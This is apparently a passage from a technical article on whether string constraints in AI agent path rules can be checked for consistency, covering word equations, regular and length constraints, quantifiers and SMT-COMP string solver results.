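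The rule that a file must lie inside a confirmed directory belongs in the first row if only the latest confirmation counts, because a variable d can then hold the directory until the user confirms another. If every earlier confirmation counts, a fixed number of variables can't store all the directories, and the logic needs something like the freeze quantifier, which makes satisfiability undecidable.

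Rules often include a test against a fixed pattern, such as "no path contains the word 'secret'". A regular expression, which describes a pattern using letters, choices and repetition, can express this test. But the results above don't cover rules that combine arbitrary regular expressions with comparisons across events. In 2015, Demri listed LTL with prefixes and regular-expression tests as another open problem.

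### Equations between strings

If no rule compares strings at different events, joining them is less dangerous, because lengths can't build up over the session. The program only has to determine which combinations of constraints can hold at one event. Many of these constraints are word equations, which are equations between strings built by joining variables and constants. Two small examples are

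x + "a" = "a" + x

x + "a" = "b" + x

The first has infinitely many solutions, namely "", "a", "aa" and so on. The second has none, because the left side always contains one more "a" than the right.

Gennadiĭ Makanin proved in 1977 that an algorithm can decide whether any given word equation has a solution. *Quadratic word equations with regular constraints and the exponent of periodicity* (2025) recounts that a proof that no such algorithm exists would have settled Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether a polynomial equation has an integer solution. Wojciech Plandowski later showed that the problem for word equations can be solved in polynomial memory. Restricted equations can be easier, and *Quadratic Word Equations with a Linear Side* (2026) reports that the problem is NP-complete for a class in which no variable occurs more than twice.

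Additional conditions on the strings can change the answer:

| Word equations together with | Example of the condition | Can an algorithm always decide them? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing else | none | yes |
| regular expressions | x consists of digits | yes |
| linear length constraints | length(x) = 2 × length(y) | unknown |
| matching brackets | every "{" in x has its own "}" | no |
| "for all" and "for some" in any order | for every x there is a y such that … | no |

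Klaus Schulz extended Makanin's result to regular expressions. The extension covers file extensions, invoice numbers in a fixed format and Cedar's wildcard patterns. It also covers a specific length limit, such as "at most 255 characters", because a regular expression can describe all strings up to a given length.

It is not known whether consistency is decidable when rules compare the lengths of two unknown strings. *The Diophantine Problem with constraints in some free-by-cyclic groups* (2026) still calls this "a major open question" in October 2026. A proof of undecidability would give a new solution to Hilbert's tenth problem. Path rules rarely need such a comparison, but a rule about shortening text might, such as one that limits a summary to half the length of the original.

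The row about brackets matters for tool calls with JSON arguments. Visibly pushdown languages can describe brackets nested to any depth, which regular expressions can't. *Visibly Pushdown Languages in Groups* (2026) explains that word equations with conditions of this kind are undecidable. A rule author can avoid the problem by writing rules about the separate fields of the JSON object instead of its text.

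The last row concerns quantified concatenation, which covers statements about joined strings that freely mix "for all" and "for some". Willard Van Orman Quine showed in 1946 that such statements can express ordinary arithmetic with addition and multiplication, so no algorithm can decide whether each one is true.

This affects the search for hidden conflicts, which needed a "for all" in the refund example too. Suppose file names may have at most 255 characters, and the agent must back up every file under its old name plus ".bak". The author wants to know whether some permitted name p leaves no permitted backup name q:

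for some p: length(p) ≤ 255 and (for all q: not (q = p + ".bak" and length(q) ≤ 255))

The equation determines q, so a program can replace q with p + ".bak". The condition becomes length(p) + 4 > 255, so every name p with 252 to 255 characters causes a conflict. This substitution works only because q has a single possible value. If the agent may choose among many backup names, the "for all" may remain.

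A negated "contains" also has an implicit "for all". The string y occurs inside x if x = u + y + v for some u and v, so "y does not occur inside x" means that x ≠ u + y + v for all u and v. *Negated String Containment is Decidable (Technical Report)* (2025) shows that an algorithm can still check consistency when the constraints apply to a single event. Michaliszyn's machine is powerful because it repeats such a test over a run of unlimited length.

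### How string solvers perform

SMT solvers combine methods for several of these problems and return "unknown" or run out of time when none of the methods succeeds. SMT-COMP, an annual competition, gives all solvers the same constraints to solve. The next table shows its 2024 results for strings without quantifiers, from *QF_Strings (Single Query Track)* (2024). Solvers had 20 minutes for each of the 32,659 problems.

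| Solver | Solved | Share solved | Out of time | Out of memory | Stopped without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3-Noodler | 32,195 | 98.6% | 206 | 19 | 235 |
| cvc5 | 30,457 | 93.3% | 2,190 | 4 | 4 |
| Z3-alpha | 29,647 | 90.8% | 2,558 | 49 | 401 |
| OSTRICH | 29,391 | 90.0% | 3,263 | 0 | 1 |

Each solver also skipped four problems. No solver gave an answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Z3-Noodler, a version of Z3 with its own method for strings, solved 32,107 problems within 24 seconds and averaged under one second of processor time per solved problem. Most of the other solvers' failures were timeouts, so an operator who uses cvc5 for path rules can expect an occasional long wait rather than an immediate "unknown".

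These constraints come from a general collection, not from agent rules, and each is a single query. A search for sessions of up to 100 calls can give the solver 100 copies of every string variable at once, which may be much harder than a typical competition problem.

SMT-COMP (2025) published its next results in August 2025, and SMT-COMP (2026) scheduled another round for this year. Individual problems from 2025 show that the choice of solver can matter a great deal. One problem, listed by SMT-LIB, has three unknown strings, a regular expression for each and a negated "contains". Of six solvers, only Z3-Noodler and its variant Z3-Noodler-Mocha solved it. Z3-Noodler proved in less than half a second that no solution exists, while cvc5, OSTRICH and Z3-alpha found no answer in 20 minutes.

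Another SMT-LIB problem uses an operation that replaces every occurrence of one string with another. Only Z3-Noodler-Mocha solved it, in about 0.3 seconds. Two solvers ran for the full 20 minutes, and the other three stopped without an answer within half a second. A path rule needs this operation to turn every backslash in a Windows path into a forward slash. The rule's author can avoid using it in the solver by having the tool record the path with forward slashes.
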